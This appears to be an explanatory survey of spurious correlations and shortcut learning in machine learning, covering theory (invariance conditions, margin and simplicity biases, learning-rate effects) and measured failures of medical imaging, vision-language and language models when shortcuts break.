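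Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95 per cent of NIH's test X-rays and 99.98 per cent of Mount Sinai's. Heatmaps showed that this network had learned to detect the metal token that marks left or right on an X-ray. Bell and Wang attribute this finding to the pneumonia model, but the study doesn't show that the pneumonia model used the token in particular. Covering up the token might not have helped much, because in a sample of 100 NIH X-rays divided into 49 regions each, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

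Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate probably had several causes. Most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which staff used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's labels also followed a looser standard than those in the other two datasets. Software assigned them from radiologists' written reports and counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Zech and colleagues could not work out how much each factor contributed. A single dataset can have confounding, selection and labelling problems, so a developer who corrects for one may still be left with the others.

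### What has to stay the same

A correlation carries over to a new source if the feature and the label are related in the same way there. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, express this as a condition on each feature a and label y:

P(a | y) in the training data = P(a | y) in the test data

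This condition means that, for a given label, the feature must be equally common in both sources. All the huskies in D stood on snow, but only 60 of the 100 in D' did, so snow fails the condition. The huskies' build and coat meet it. Barsbey and colleagues call a feature "spurious" only if it fails, but the condition can apply to any feature, whether or not it is part of the task.

A model's predicted probabilities also depend on how common each label is. Suppose a shadow on the lung appears in 80 per cent of ill patients and 10 per cent of healthy ones at both hospitals in the example. At A, where 40 per cent of patients are ill, a patient with the shadow has an 84 per cent chance of being ill. At B, where 2 per cent are ill, the chance is only 14 per cent. The shadow meets the condition and ranks patients equally well at both hospitals, but a model that learned its probabilities at A would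 give far too many warnings at B. Zech and colleagues found that models trained at NIH gave badly wrong probabilities at Mount Sinai, and vice versa. Veitch and colleagues set this problem aside by considering only changes of source that keep the label equally common.

Veitch and colleagues also assume that causal relationships stay fixed between sources, while the confounder's distribution or the selection rule can change. For example, books might be rare in the training reviews but common later, or a model trained on frequently reviewed films might have to rate all films. This assumption is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't guarantee that the intended feature will carry over. If book buyers like long reviews and clothing buyers dislike them, the effect of length on helpfulness depends on the mix of products, and a model can't learn from one shop what that effect will be in another.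 Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that such interactions can make learning across sources impossible.

Some spurious correlations do carry over well. Griffith and colleagues point out that a model that predicts positive COVID-19 tests in London should also work in the North East of England if people get tests for similar reasons in both places, but it would do worse at predicting who has COVID-19 in the whole population. Zech and colleagues describe a similar problem with collapsed lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model could learn to detect the tube, and this might work at any hospital, since the treatment is common practice. But in an emergency department it could miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they don't have a tube yet.

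### When the correlation reverses

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, presents a theorem that any predictor that uses spurious features must do badly in some environment. The result follows almost directly from his definitions, which count a feature as spurious only if its relation to the label changes somewhere. His simulation is more informative, since it shows how large the damage can be and that more data does not reduce it. It uses two unrelated hidden quantities, U and Z, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1:

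intended feature = U + noise

spurious feature = s × Z + noise

outcome = 2U + Z + noise

Z is the confounder. The spurious feature tends to rise with the outcome in the training data, where s is +1, and to fall as the outcome rises in the test data, where s is −1. Fokoué trained a model on both features and found that its average squared error was about 18 times as large in testing as in training, however many training examples it had. When he also gave the model Z, the ratio fell to 1.06. But developers often haven't measured the confounder or don't know what it is.

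The algebra explains why sample size makes no difference. With plenty of data, the model gives the spurious feature a weight b, which is close to 1 when that feature has little noise. In training, the model accounts for most of Z and leaves an error of (1 − b)Z. After the reversal it adjusts in the wrong direction and leaves an error of (1 + b)Z. Since Z has a variance of 1, the average squared error rises by

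(1 + b)² − (1 − b)² = 4b

The number of examples doesn't appear in this formula. More data only helps the model settle on b more precisely.

The factor of 18 depends on the amount of noise, which Fokoué does not state. The ratio is about 18 if each noise term has a standard deviation of 0.2, but only about 3.6 if it is 0.5. In the less noisy case, a model that used only the intended feature would have an error of about 1.2 in both training and testing. The model that uses both features has an error of about 0.2 in training and 4.1 in testing, so minimising the training error leads to the model with the higher test error.

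Real equipment can produce something like a complete reversal. Mount Sinai's image archive stored X-rays from the emergency department's portable scanners with the colours inverted, so that air appeared white. A model that had learned what brightness means from the hospital's other X-rays would have interpreted it the wrong way round in these.

### Why a held-out test misses the problem

The hospital's mark would pass a held-out test for the same reason the snow rule passed on the photographs held back from D. If the developer of the two-hospital model held out a fifth of the 2,000 scans, the test set would contain about 80 ill patients from A and four from B, and the mark would again give an AUC of about 0.79. A larger test set would only make that figure more precise.

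Zech and colleagues guarded against memorisation by ending training when performance on a separate set of patients stopped improving. But those patients came from the same hospitals as the training data, so recognising the hospital would have improved performance on them too.

Even a model meant for a single hospital may learn from data from several sources. Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department, classifying all 6,254 test images correctly. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent) than in the emergency department (32.8 per cent). The researchers later discovered that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. A random test set from Mount Sinai would include X-rays from both kinds of scanner, so a model that used the scanner difference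 to predict pneumonia could keep passing until the hospital replaced its machines.

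## Why does a model learn the spurious feature when a better one is available?

Why a model learns a spurious feature depends on how well the intended feature predicts the label. If the intended feature is sometimes wrong in the training data, even the best possible predictor may rely on a spurious one. If the intended feature is always right, the model could predict the label without the spurious feature, so any reliance on it must come from how training works.

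### When the intended feature makes mistakes

Suppose half the dogs in a dataset are huskies. The coat, as visible in the photograph, indicates the correct label 90 per cent of the time, and the background does so 95 per cent of the time in the training data. For a given label, their errors are independent. The probability that only the background is right is 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095, and the probability that only the coat is right is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. When the two disagree, the background is therefore right 0.095/(0.095 + 0.045), or 68 per cent, of the time.

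The best possible predictor from these two features follows the background whenever they disagree. When they agree, it doesn't matter which one it follows, so in effect it always gives the background's answer. Its accuracy then depends entirely on the background:

| Rule | In training | Where the link is gone | Where the link is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best predictor in training | 95% | 50% | 5% |
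| Coat alone | 90% | 90% | 90% |

No flaw in the training method is needed to get this result, and more photographs from the same source wouldn't change it.

If a better view of the coat made it right more than 95 per cent of the time, the best predictor would follow it instead. But several weak spurious features can together outweigh a stronger intended one. When features make independent mistakes, the best predictor gives a feature that is right with probability q a weight of ln(q/(1 − q)), which is 2.9 for 95 per cent and 2.2 for 90 per cent. Suppose the coat is right 95 per cent of the time and two spurious features are each right 90 per cent of the time. The spurious features have a combined weight of 4.4, so the predictor follows them whenever both disagree with the coat. It is 98 per cent accurate in training, but only 18 per cent accurate if both spurious correlations reverse.

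*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2021) describes a similar case in which both features are continuous and noisy. As the noise in the intended feature shrinks to zero, the best predictor stops using the spurious one. Noise may explain many failures in medicine, where signs of disease are often ambiguous, but it does not explain failures on cows and camels well, because the animals can be told apart by shape in almost any photograph.

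### When the intended feature is always right

Nagarajan and colleagues therefore studied tasks that a model ought to find easy. They start from a set of possible sources and write L_E(h) for the error of a classifier h on source E. The ideal classifier is the one whose worst error is smallest:

h* = the h that minimises the largest L_E(h) over all sources E

The features that h* uses are the intended ones, which they call "invariant", and the rest are spurious. They then impose five conditions, each ruling out a more obvious reason for failure. The intended features determine the label without error in every source, and the distribution of these features is the same across sources. For a given label, the spurious feature is independent of the intended ones. In training, the spurious feature takes only two values, such as grass and sand. Finally, the two kinds of feature are separate in the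 input, so the model doesn't have to disentangle them.

In the simplest such task, the intended feature x is +1 for a husky and −1 for any other dog, and the background z is +1 for snow and −1 for grass. The background matches the label with probability p, say 0.95. A linear classifier computes the score wx + sz and predicts "husky" if the score is positive.

Many different weights w and s would classify every dog correctly. Nagarajan and colleagues build on earlier work showing that, under some conditions, a linear classifier trained for long enough approaches the max-margin classifier, which leaves the widest possible gap between the two labels. Among the classifiers that give every training example a score of at least 1 in the right direction, this one has the smallest norm, √(w² + s²).

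Let w be the classifier's weight on the animal and s its weight on the background. A husky on snow requires w + s ≥ 1, and a husky on grass requires w − s ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are w = 1 and s = 0, so the max-margin classifier gives the background no weight, even if only one husky in a thousand stands on grass. It is therefore puzzling that real models rely on backgrounds.

### Why the exceptions are cheap to fit

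In the simple task, every husky looks equally like a husky. Suppose instead that x is a score for coat and build that is positive for every husky and negative for every other dog, so it still determines the label. Most of the huskies stand on snow, and because there are so many, some are borderline, with scores as low as 0.2. The few on grass all happen to score at least 1. Most of the other dogs stand on grass, and some have scores as high as −0.2, while the few on snow all score −1 or lower.

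The classifier now has to satisfy

0.2w + s ≥ 1 for the least typical husky on snow

w − s ≥ 1 for the least typical husky on grass

If the classifier ignores the background, s is 0 and w has to be 5. If it uses the background, w = 1.67 and s = 0.67 are enough, and the norm falls from 5 to about 1.8. The max-margin classifier therefore uses the background. It classifies every training photograph correctly, but it gives a husky on grass a score of 1.67x − 0.67. That score is negative if x is below 0.4, so the classifier gets borderline huskies on grass wrong.

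Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. The classifier can use the background for the majority of examples and the intended feature mainly for the exceptions, and fitting a few exceptions takes a smaller norm than fitting everything. Let r be the norm needed to fit the exceptions with the intended features alone, divided by the norm needed to fit the whole dataset that way. Leaving out some small correction terms, they prove that the weight on the spurious feature satisfies

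1 − 2√r ≤ s ≤ 1/r − 1

In the example, r is 1/5, so the limits are about 0.1 and 4, and the actual weight is 0.67. As exceptions become rarer, r shrinks towards 0 and the lower limit rises towards 1. Reversing the background then lowers a score of about 1 by about 2. If fitting the exceptions takes as large a norm as fitting everything, r is 1 and the upper limit is 0.

The argument depends on the norm growing as the dataset grows. Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed this for linear classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on two classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They suspect the norm grows because larger samples include more of the rare, difficult examples, but they did not prove it. They also trained max-margin classifiers to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, adding a two-valued feature and varying how often it matched the label. When they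 reversed this feature in testing, the classifiers trained with a stronger correlation were less accurate.

The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but the researchers found failures that fit the same explanation in a ResNet, a common type of deep image network. They drew coloured lines on CIFAR-10 photographs and matched the colours to the class in half of the training images. The network's accuracy fell by roughly 10 percentage points or more when the colours no longer matched.

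In another experiment, researchers tinted nearly all of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and about 20 of 18,000 green, regardless of the animal. When they tested on green photographs only, accuracy fell by roughly 20 points or more. They attribute the drop to the difference between two colour channels, which gives a copy of the picture in the blue photographs but a negative of it in the green ones. A model that uses this difference does well on blue photographs and badly on green ones. Checking only whether tint correlated with species would not have revealed the problem.

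### Why training is slow to correct itself

Training usually stops long before a linear classifier reaches the maximum margin. This matters even in the simple task with only four combinations of animal and background, where the max-margin classifier ignores the background. Nagarajan and colleagues worked out what happens if both weights start at 0 and training reduces an exponential loss in very small steps. After training time t, the weights are

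w = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt)(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

s = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt) / (1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

If p is 0.95, the spurious weight s initially grows 90 per cent as fast as the intended weight w, because the background agrees with the label in 95 per cent of the examples and disagrees in 5 per cent. The spurious weight then levels off at about 1.5 and does not fall, while the intended weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically. The ratio s/w is 0.62 at t = 10, 0.24 at t = 1,000 and 0.11 at t = 1,000,000, so training a thousand times longer only about halves the ratio. By then the classifier gets every example right by a wide margin, and the loss is so small that each further step barely changes the weights.

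At t = 1,000, this classifier would still recognise a typical husky on grass, with x = 1, but would misclassify any with a score below 0.24. Nagarajan and colleagues call this second effect a statistical skew. It depends on the number of exceptions, whereas the geometric skew depends on where they lie.

To isolate the statistical skew, researchers made two copies of each training image, one whose spurious feature matched the label and one whose spurious feature didn't. They then duplicated the matching copies until there were ten for every mismatched one. Duplicates add no new difficult examples, so they leave the geometry unchanged. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on the unbalanced data still performed worse than those trained on balanced data when the researchers changed the spurious feature at test time.

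Nagarajan and colleagues also proved that, in their class of easy tasks, linear classifiers don't rely on the spurious feature if neither skew is present. They don't claim this for deep networks or harder tasks, where they expect many other causes of failure.

### Simple features crowd out complex ones

So far, a straight line could separate the labels using the intended feature. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied features that differ in complexity. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to predict the label from it as accurately as possible. A feature that is high for one label and low for the other needs one piece, while a feature whose range is divided into five bands with alternating labels needs four.

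One of the researchers' artificial datasets had one simple feature with a single threshold and 49 complex features with five bands each. Any one of the 50 was enough to determine the label. To find out which features a network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples and checked whether the predictions changed. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all the others had no effect. When the researchers removed the simple feature from the training data, the networks learned the complex ones and reached 100 per cent accuracy.

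Shah and colleagues found the same result with images. They placed a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car, or a one above a truck, and trained four standard image networks to separate the two combinations. All four relied only on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

In another experiment, the simple feature was right only 95 per cent of the time, while each of the complex ones was always right. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95 per cent on held-out data, although they could reach 100 per cent without it. The argument about noisy intended features can't explain this, because the shortcut reduced accuracy even on data from the same source. Most of these networks scored above 99 per cent on the training data, so they had probably memorised many of the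 examples where the simple feature was wrong.

Researchers call the tendency to learn simpler features simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues proved that it occurs in a small network with one hidden layer, on a dataset with one simple and one slightly more complex feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because the field had no general definition of a feature. Their paper, *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, defines the bias rigorously and shows that it occurs in networks of this kind.

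Simplicity bias explains reliance on spurious features only if those features tend to be simple, as Shah and colleagues hypothesize. This is plausible for snow, which a model can detect by adding up the brightness of the lower pixels. But a preference for simple rules also helps by making a model less likely to learn something like the 20-feature rule for otterhounds, which fitted the training data by chance. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), the bias can do harm even without a shortcut if one group's examples are more complex for the model than another's.

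### How easily a model can extract the feature

A feature may be easy to learn because it is simple or because it is large. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it. They built datasets with two features, one more predictive and the other more available, and compared how each trained model used them with how a statistically optimal classifier would. This comparison matters because some reliance on a spurious feature may be optimal for the training data, as the 90/95 example shows.

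One way to make a feature more available is to multiply its values by a constant α greater than 1. This adds no information, but it speeds up learning. In a linear model, the gradient for the feature's weight becomes α times as large, and each change in that weight has α times the effect on the score. The feature's contribution therefore grows α² times as fast at first.

Hermann and colleagues trained networks on data with two predictive features and amplified one of them. When both features predicted the label correctly 90 per cent of the time, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive. For example, when one feature was amplified 64 times relative to the other and was correct 85 per cent of the time, against 90 per cent for the other, networks relied on it more than the optimal classifier would. Deeper networks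 relied on it even more.

Linear models showed little of this bias. The two labels overlapped in these datasets, so no linear model could fit every example and the max-margin argument doesn't apply. The finding therefore doesn't conflict with the results of Nagarajan and colleagues. Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide two-layer networks mathematically. Under simplifying assumptions, they found that the bias is absent if the network is linear and present if it uses ReLU units, a standard nonlinear component.

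In pictures, a feature can be more available because it covers more pixels. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet on images of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. When they enlarged the circle to make it four times as available, the network was biased towards it even when the square was more predictive. The researchers suggest that this may be why models use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does. They also describe an earlier experiment on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, which also filled the background. As the experimenters faded the background, models increasingly classified by shape.

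### When the data leave the choice open

The original dataset D had no exceptions, so the coat rule and the snow rule fit it equally well. This is called underspecification. Something other than the data must then determine which rule the model learns. This could be the training method, the structure of the network or even the units of measurement.

For example, suppose the least typical husky in D has a coat score of 0.2, and the background is again +1 for snow and −1 for grass. The max-margin classifier gives the coat a weight of 0.19 and the background a weight of 0.96, so a husky on grass needs a coat score above 5 to be classified correctly. If the background is instead recorded as +0.1 and −0.1, the weights become 4 and 2, and a husky on grass needs a coat score above only 0.05. The classifier then correctly labels every husky on grass that is at least as typical as the least typical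 husky in D. The two versions of the dataset contain the same information, and each classifier labels every photograph in its version correctly.

A learner must have some tendency of this kind, because otherwise it couldn't choose between the rules. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) suggests that shortcut learning may be common to biological and artificial learning systems. But the tendencies can differ between systems, and developers can change some of them.

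### Can a larger learning rate help?

In most of the experiments above, which date from 2020 to 2023, researchers treated reliance on easy features as the default behaviour of neural networks. In 2025, Barsbey and colleagues showed how much this behaviour depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model during training. They trained networks on datasets where a spurious feature usually matched the label, then tested them on data where the two were unrelated.

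In one dataset, the colour of a handwritten digit matched its label in 97.5 per cent of the training images. The test accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet ranged from 68.3 to 91.5 per cent depending on the learning rate, and larger rates generally did better. Test accuracy varied by about 31 points for a deeper ResNet but only about 3 for a simple fully connected network. The learning rate also affected a transformer that classified CelebA portraits. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where it did worst, ranged from 41 to 48 per cent.

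Barsbey and colleagues think that a large learning rate makes a network rely less on the shortcut because of the exceptions, the examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Early in training, the network learns the easy feature and gets most of the exceptions wrong. A large learning rate makes its scores grow quickly, so these wrong answers soon have large scores. The usual loss is ln(1 + eᵏ) for a wrong answer with a score of size k and ln(1 + e⁻ᵏ) for a right one. If 2.5 per cent of the examples are exceptions and all scores have the same size, the exceptions account for about 10 per cent of the total loss at k = 1 and about 95 per cent at k = 5. Training then mostly adjusts the network to fit the exceptions, which pushes it away from the shortcut.

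In support of this, they found that networks did better on the test if exceptions had dominated the loss more strongly at some point in training. This is only a correlation, and they say they are far from a complete explanation. But they cast doubt on an earlier proposal that large learning rates help by making the losses on exceptions and ordinary examples more equal, because in two of their datasets the losses were more equal at low rates.

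Changing the batch size, the momentum or the penalty on large weights shifted accuracy on the coloured digits about as much as changing the learning rate did. Barsbey and colleagues favour the learning rate partly because it also made the networks easier to compress. A developer who tuned any of these settings on held-out data from the same source might not notice the benefit, since a network that got every exception wrong would lose only 2.5 points of accuracy.

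Shah and colleagues had also varied the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight penalty, and their networks still relied entirely on the simple feature. The type of network may explain part of the difference, because Shah and colleagues used fully connected networks for that test. When Barsbey and colleagues trained a fully connected network on combined digits and photographs, its accuracy stayed between 35.2 and 35.4 per cent whatever the learning rate. The proposed mechanism also depends on exceptions to the spurious rule. D has none, so a model that learned the snow rule would make no mistakes for a larger learning rate to amplify.

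## How badly do current models fail when the correlation breaks?

Researchers measure the damage from a shortcut by comparing a model's accuracy on examples where the spurious correlation holds with its accuracy on examples where it doesn't. In recent tests, the drop ranges from a few percentage points to more than 40, depending on the model and on how the researchers broke the correlation.

### Language models

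CLADDER is a 2023 program that generates yes/no questions about cause and effect. Each question describes how a few variables influence one another, gives some probabilities and asks, for example, whether a treatment would make recovery more likely. The program can produce fresh questions for every test, so memorising old ones shouldn't help, but Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found patterns in the questions that give away many of the answers.

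A question in the CLADDER benchmark might state that 40 per cent of untreated patients recover, compared with 60 per cent of treated ones. The treatment might still be useless if healthier patients were more likely to take it, but a model can answer nearly all CLADDER questions of this type correctly by comparing the two numbers and ignoring the causal information. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a fairly simple model that combines many decision trees, on surface features of the text, and it answered 87 per cent of all the benchmark's questions correctly.

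The strongest recent language models often score above 90 per cent on the causal-reasoning benchmark CLADDER. To test whether these models reason about causes, researchers generated 9,866 new questions and deleted information needed to solve them. The accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points when the questions lacked the causal relationships, the background conditions or both. When the researchers deleted some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

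The small drop doesn't prove that the models ignore causal information when they have it. A model could reason properly from the full question and compare the numbers only when the rest is missing. For at least two of CLADDER's ten question types, comparing the numbers nearly always gives the right answer.

The results on CounterBench, a similar benchmark from another group, are harder to dismiss. Frontier models scored between 48.6 and 52.2 per cent on it, 29 to 44 points below their scores on CLADDER. Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely learned CLADDER's patterns from copies of its data in their training sets, but they could not check this without access to those sets. The random forest's result fits this explanation poorly. It had trained only on CLADDER but scored 79.1 per cent on CounterBench, so at least some surface patterns carry over, and the frontier models don't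 seem to use them.

Removing a single word can also make a model fail. GPT-5.2 answered one CLADDER question correctly in all 100 attempts, but almost always got it wrong once the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question about other variables correctly in only 8 per cent of attempts. These individual examples show that such failures happen, but not how often.

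In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately taught models a shortcut. They trained seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews. Every positive review in the training data mentioned the ambiance and no negative review did, so the pattern had no exceptions, as in dataset D. They then tested the models on 4,279 reviews that broke the pattern.

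Africa and Mani left out runs in which a model had failed to learn the shortcut, so their results don't measure how often models learn one. They tested the effect of consistency training, which rewards a model for giving consistent answers across repeated attempts or rewordings. Training on the models' own answers reduced their reliance on the shortcut in only about half of 173 runs, and the average change was 0.3 points. This is not very surprising, because a model that always treats "ambiance" as praise is already consistent.

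Most textbook math problems contain only the numbers a solver needs, so a model could learn the shortcut of using every number it is given. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, tested models on Math500-Noop, a set of 500 problems to which another language model had added one or two irrelevant conditions. One problem defines f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2) and asks for f(−2) + f(−1) + f(0). The altered version adds that a = 7 and b = −5, but neither letter appears in the formula, so the answer is still 14/3.

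The irrelevant conditions reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by 39 per cent in relative terms, equivalent to a fall from 60 per cent of problems solved to about 37 per cent. After 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers, the relative drop was only about 17 per cent. The models tested had 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, probably far fewer than frontier systems have. Extra text might also confuse a small model for other reasons, so a learned shortcut may not explain the whole drop.

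Fu and colleagues tried a different misleading cue on larger models. They kept each model's written reasoning fixed and added a sentence to the prompt that suggested a wrong answer. GPT-4's accuracy at adding nine-digit numbers fell from almost 100 to about 83 per cent, while the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a newer reasoning model, fell only from 99.6 to 97.8 per cent. The suggestion did not change GPT-4's accuracy on a set of school word problems.

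### Images

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. If most of the roads in its training photographs had cars on them, it might report a car in any image of a road. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this by asking a model whether an object was present in images that showed the object's usual surroundings without the object. The model wrongly reported the object in 61.2 per cent of images where the researchers had blanked it out, 64.8 per cent of those where software had filled the gap, and 56.0 per cent of images selected because they showed typical surroundings without the object.

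The error rate was nearly as high on the selected images, which did not depend on removing an object. This matters because a car-shaped hole might itself suggest a car, and software that fills a hole can leave traces.

The model might simply tend to answer yes. Results from the same study on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether particular objects appear in photographs, make this an unlikely explanation for the whole effect. Half of the questions concern absent objects, which in this version of the benchmark are a random selection. If a model answers yes to a share y of all questions, and to a share r of those about objects that are present, then it answers yes to

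2y − r

of those about absent ones. For LLaVA-1.6-7B, one of three models in the study, y is 37.3 per cent and r is 54.5, so the false-alarm rate is about 20 per cent. The other two have similar rates. That is about a third of the rate for images with the object's usual surroundings, although the two tests used different images.

The researchers also tested the three models on four groups of images: those with both the object and its usual surroundings, those with only the object, those with only the surroundings, and those with neither. The table also lists the models' false-alarm rates from POPE.

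| Model | False alarms for random absent objects | Accuracy over the four groups | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 20% | 54.4% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 23% | 62.7% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19% | 59.8% | 47.5% |

All three models did worse than chance in their weakest group, since random guessing would get half of the yes/no questions right. The failures were much milder on another benchmark, Causal-HalBench, where altering the images reduced the three models' accuracy on questions about contextual objects by only 3.5 to 5.1 points compared with the originals. The researchers built the harder test partly to demonstrate their own remedy, which may have led them to look for cases where models fail badly.

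In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the traces that cameras and image processing leave in pictures. Unlike backgrounds, these traces are mostly invisible to people. For example, in a large collection of web images, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, so traces of the camera could help a model predict the subject.

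To test whether models use such marks, the researchers assigned one of 22 JPEG compression settings to each class of object in ImageNet. They varied the proportion of training photographs compressed with their class's setting instead of a random one, and trained a ResNet on each version. When the correlation was strong, accuracy fell on the original test photographs but rose on test photographs compressed with the same scheme. A weak correlation caused no noticeable drop.

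The natural correlation between compression and class in ImageNet is very weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, so compression marks probably reduce a model's accuracy only slightly on ordinary photographs. In the web images, the correlation between camera settings and subject was 0.255, although the two figures are hard to compare because they involve different numbers of categories. Stojnić and colleagues found that models trained on web images with a stronger correlation were worse at recognising objects. But they strengthened the correlation by keeping only the 40 most common topics for each combination of camera settings, and the narrower range of topics could explain part of the difference.

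Medical images can contain signs of what a doctor already suspects, like the chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious lesion with blue or purple ink before a biopsy. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that adding ink dots to artificial pictures of skin made OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a small vision-language model, give a higher probability that the lesion was malignant.

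When the prompt contained no example cases, the dots affected the model's judgement of both light and dark skin. Adding example cases removed the effect for light skin but not for dark skin. A hospital that tested the model with one prompt and then used another might therefore miss the problem for some or all of its patients.

A related model, OpenFlamingo-4B, gave a lower probability of cancer when the background showed a face, neck or scalp. The part of the body can be medical evidence, but skin cancer is common on the sun-exposed skin of the head and neck, and Janizek and colleagues warn that lower estimates there could lead to missed diagnoses. But their experiments with edited pictures measured changes in probability, not how many patients would be misdiagnosed.

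### Older cases

In 2018, Beery, Van Horn and Perona showed in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* that image classifiers could miss a cow on a beach. They measured the problem with camera traps, which photograph passing wildlife automatically, and found that error rates roughly doubled at locations that were not in the training data. Camera-trap photographs are now a standard test of distribution shift.

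Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95 per cent of waterbirds appear on water and 95 per cent of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show a waterbird on land. A network with standard training averaged 97.3 per cent accuracy, but only 60 per cent on its worst combination of bird type and background.

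Waterbirds is still difficult for some models trained on much broader data, such as CLIP, which learned to match web images with their captions. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* reports that an early version of CLIP, with no training on Waterbirds, had an average accuracy of 90.8 per cent but a worst-group accuracy of only 44.9 per cent. Ordinary training on Waterbirds raised the worst-group accuracy to 54.4 per cent, and methods designed for the problem raised it to between 73.7 and 79.6 per cent.

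COVID-19 detectors failed much like the pneumonia models that Zech and colleagues examined. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on public collections of chest X-rays. The networks' AUC was close to 1 on held-out X-rays from the same sources, but only about 0.7 to 0.8 on X-rays from elsewhere. They had used features such as text markers and the position of the patient's shoulders. In the same year, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course from chest images, and judged that flawed methods or biased data made all of the models unfit for clinical use.

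McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the standard training data, a second sentence that uses only words from the first usually does follow. But "The nurse was called by the guard" does not imply "The nurse called the guard". BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored about 84 per cent on the standard test but far below chance on pairs where relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer.

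McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) later trained 100 copies of BERT that differed only in random details of training. The copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the usual test, but between 0 and 66.2 per cent on sentences that swapped the subject and object. A developer could hardly have used the usual test to choose between them.

### When accuracy on old and new data rises together

Despite these cases, performance on familiar data and performance elsewhere are often closely related across many models. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected a new set of test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but models that did better on the old photographs also did better on the new ones.

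In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same relationship for larger changes in the data, including satellite images from other years and regions and images from camera traps in new locations. On suitably scaled axes, the results for different models fell close to a straight line. Exceptions included some artificially corrupted photographs and a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. Still, the finding gives developers a good reason to keep improving accuracy on the data they have, even if they will use the model on data from another source.

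Models can keep the same accuracy ranking on new data even if they all use shortcuts. If every model relies on snow to the same extent, accuracy will fall for all of them when the snow disappears, but their ranking will stay the same. The ranking reverses only if models gain accuracy on familiar data by relying more on the spurious feature. That happened when Zech and colleagues made their artificial training sets more unbalanced.

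An average over a new dataset can also hide a reversal in part of it. Suppose a test set has 800 photographs where the background still fits the label and 200 where it is misleading:

| Model | Background fits | Background misleads | All 1,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% | 66% |
| B | 90% | 30% | 78% |

Model B is 12 points better overall but 20 points worse on the photographs with misleading backgrounds. A developer who saw only the averages would choose B.

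*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches a new dataset for hidden groups of examples on which models that were more accurate on the old data do worse. The method found such groups in several widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the new data.

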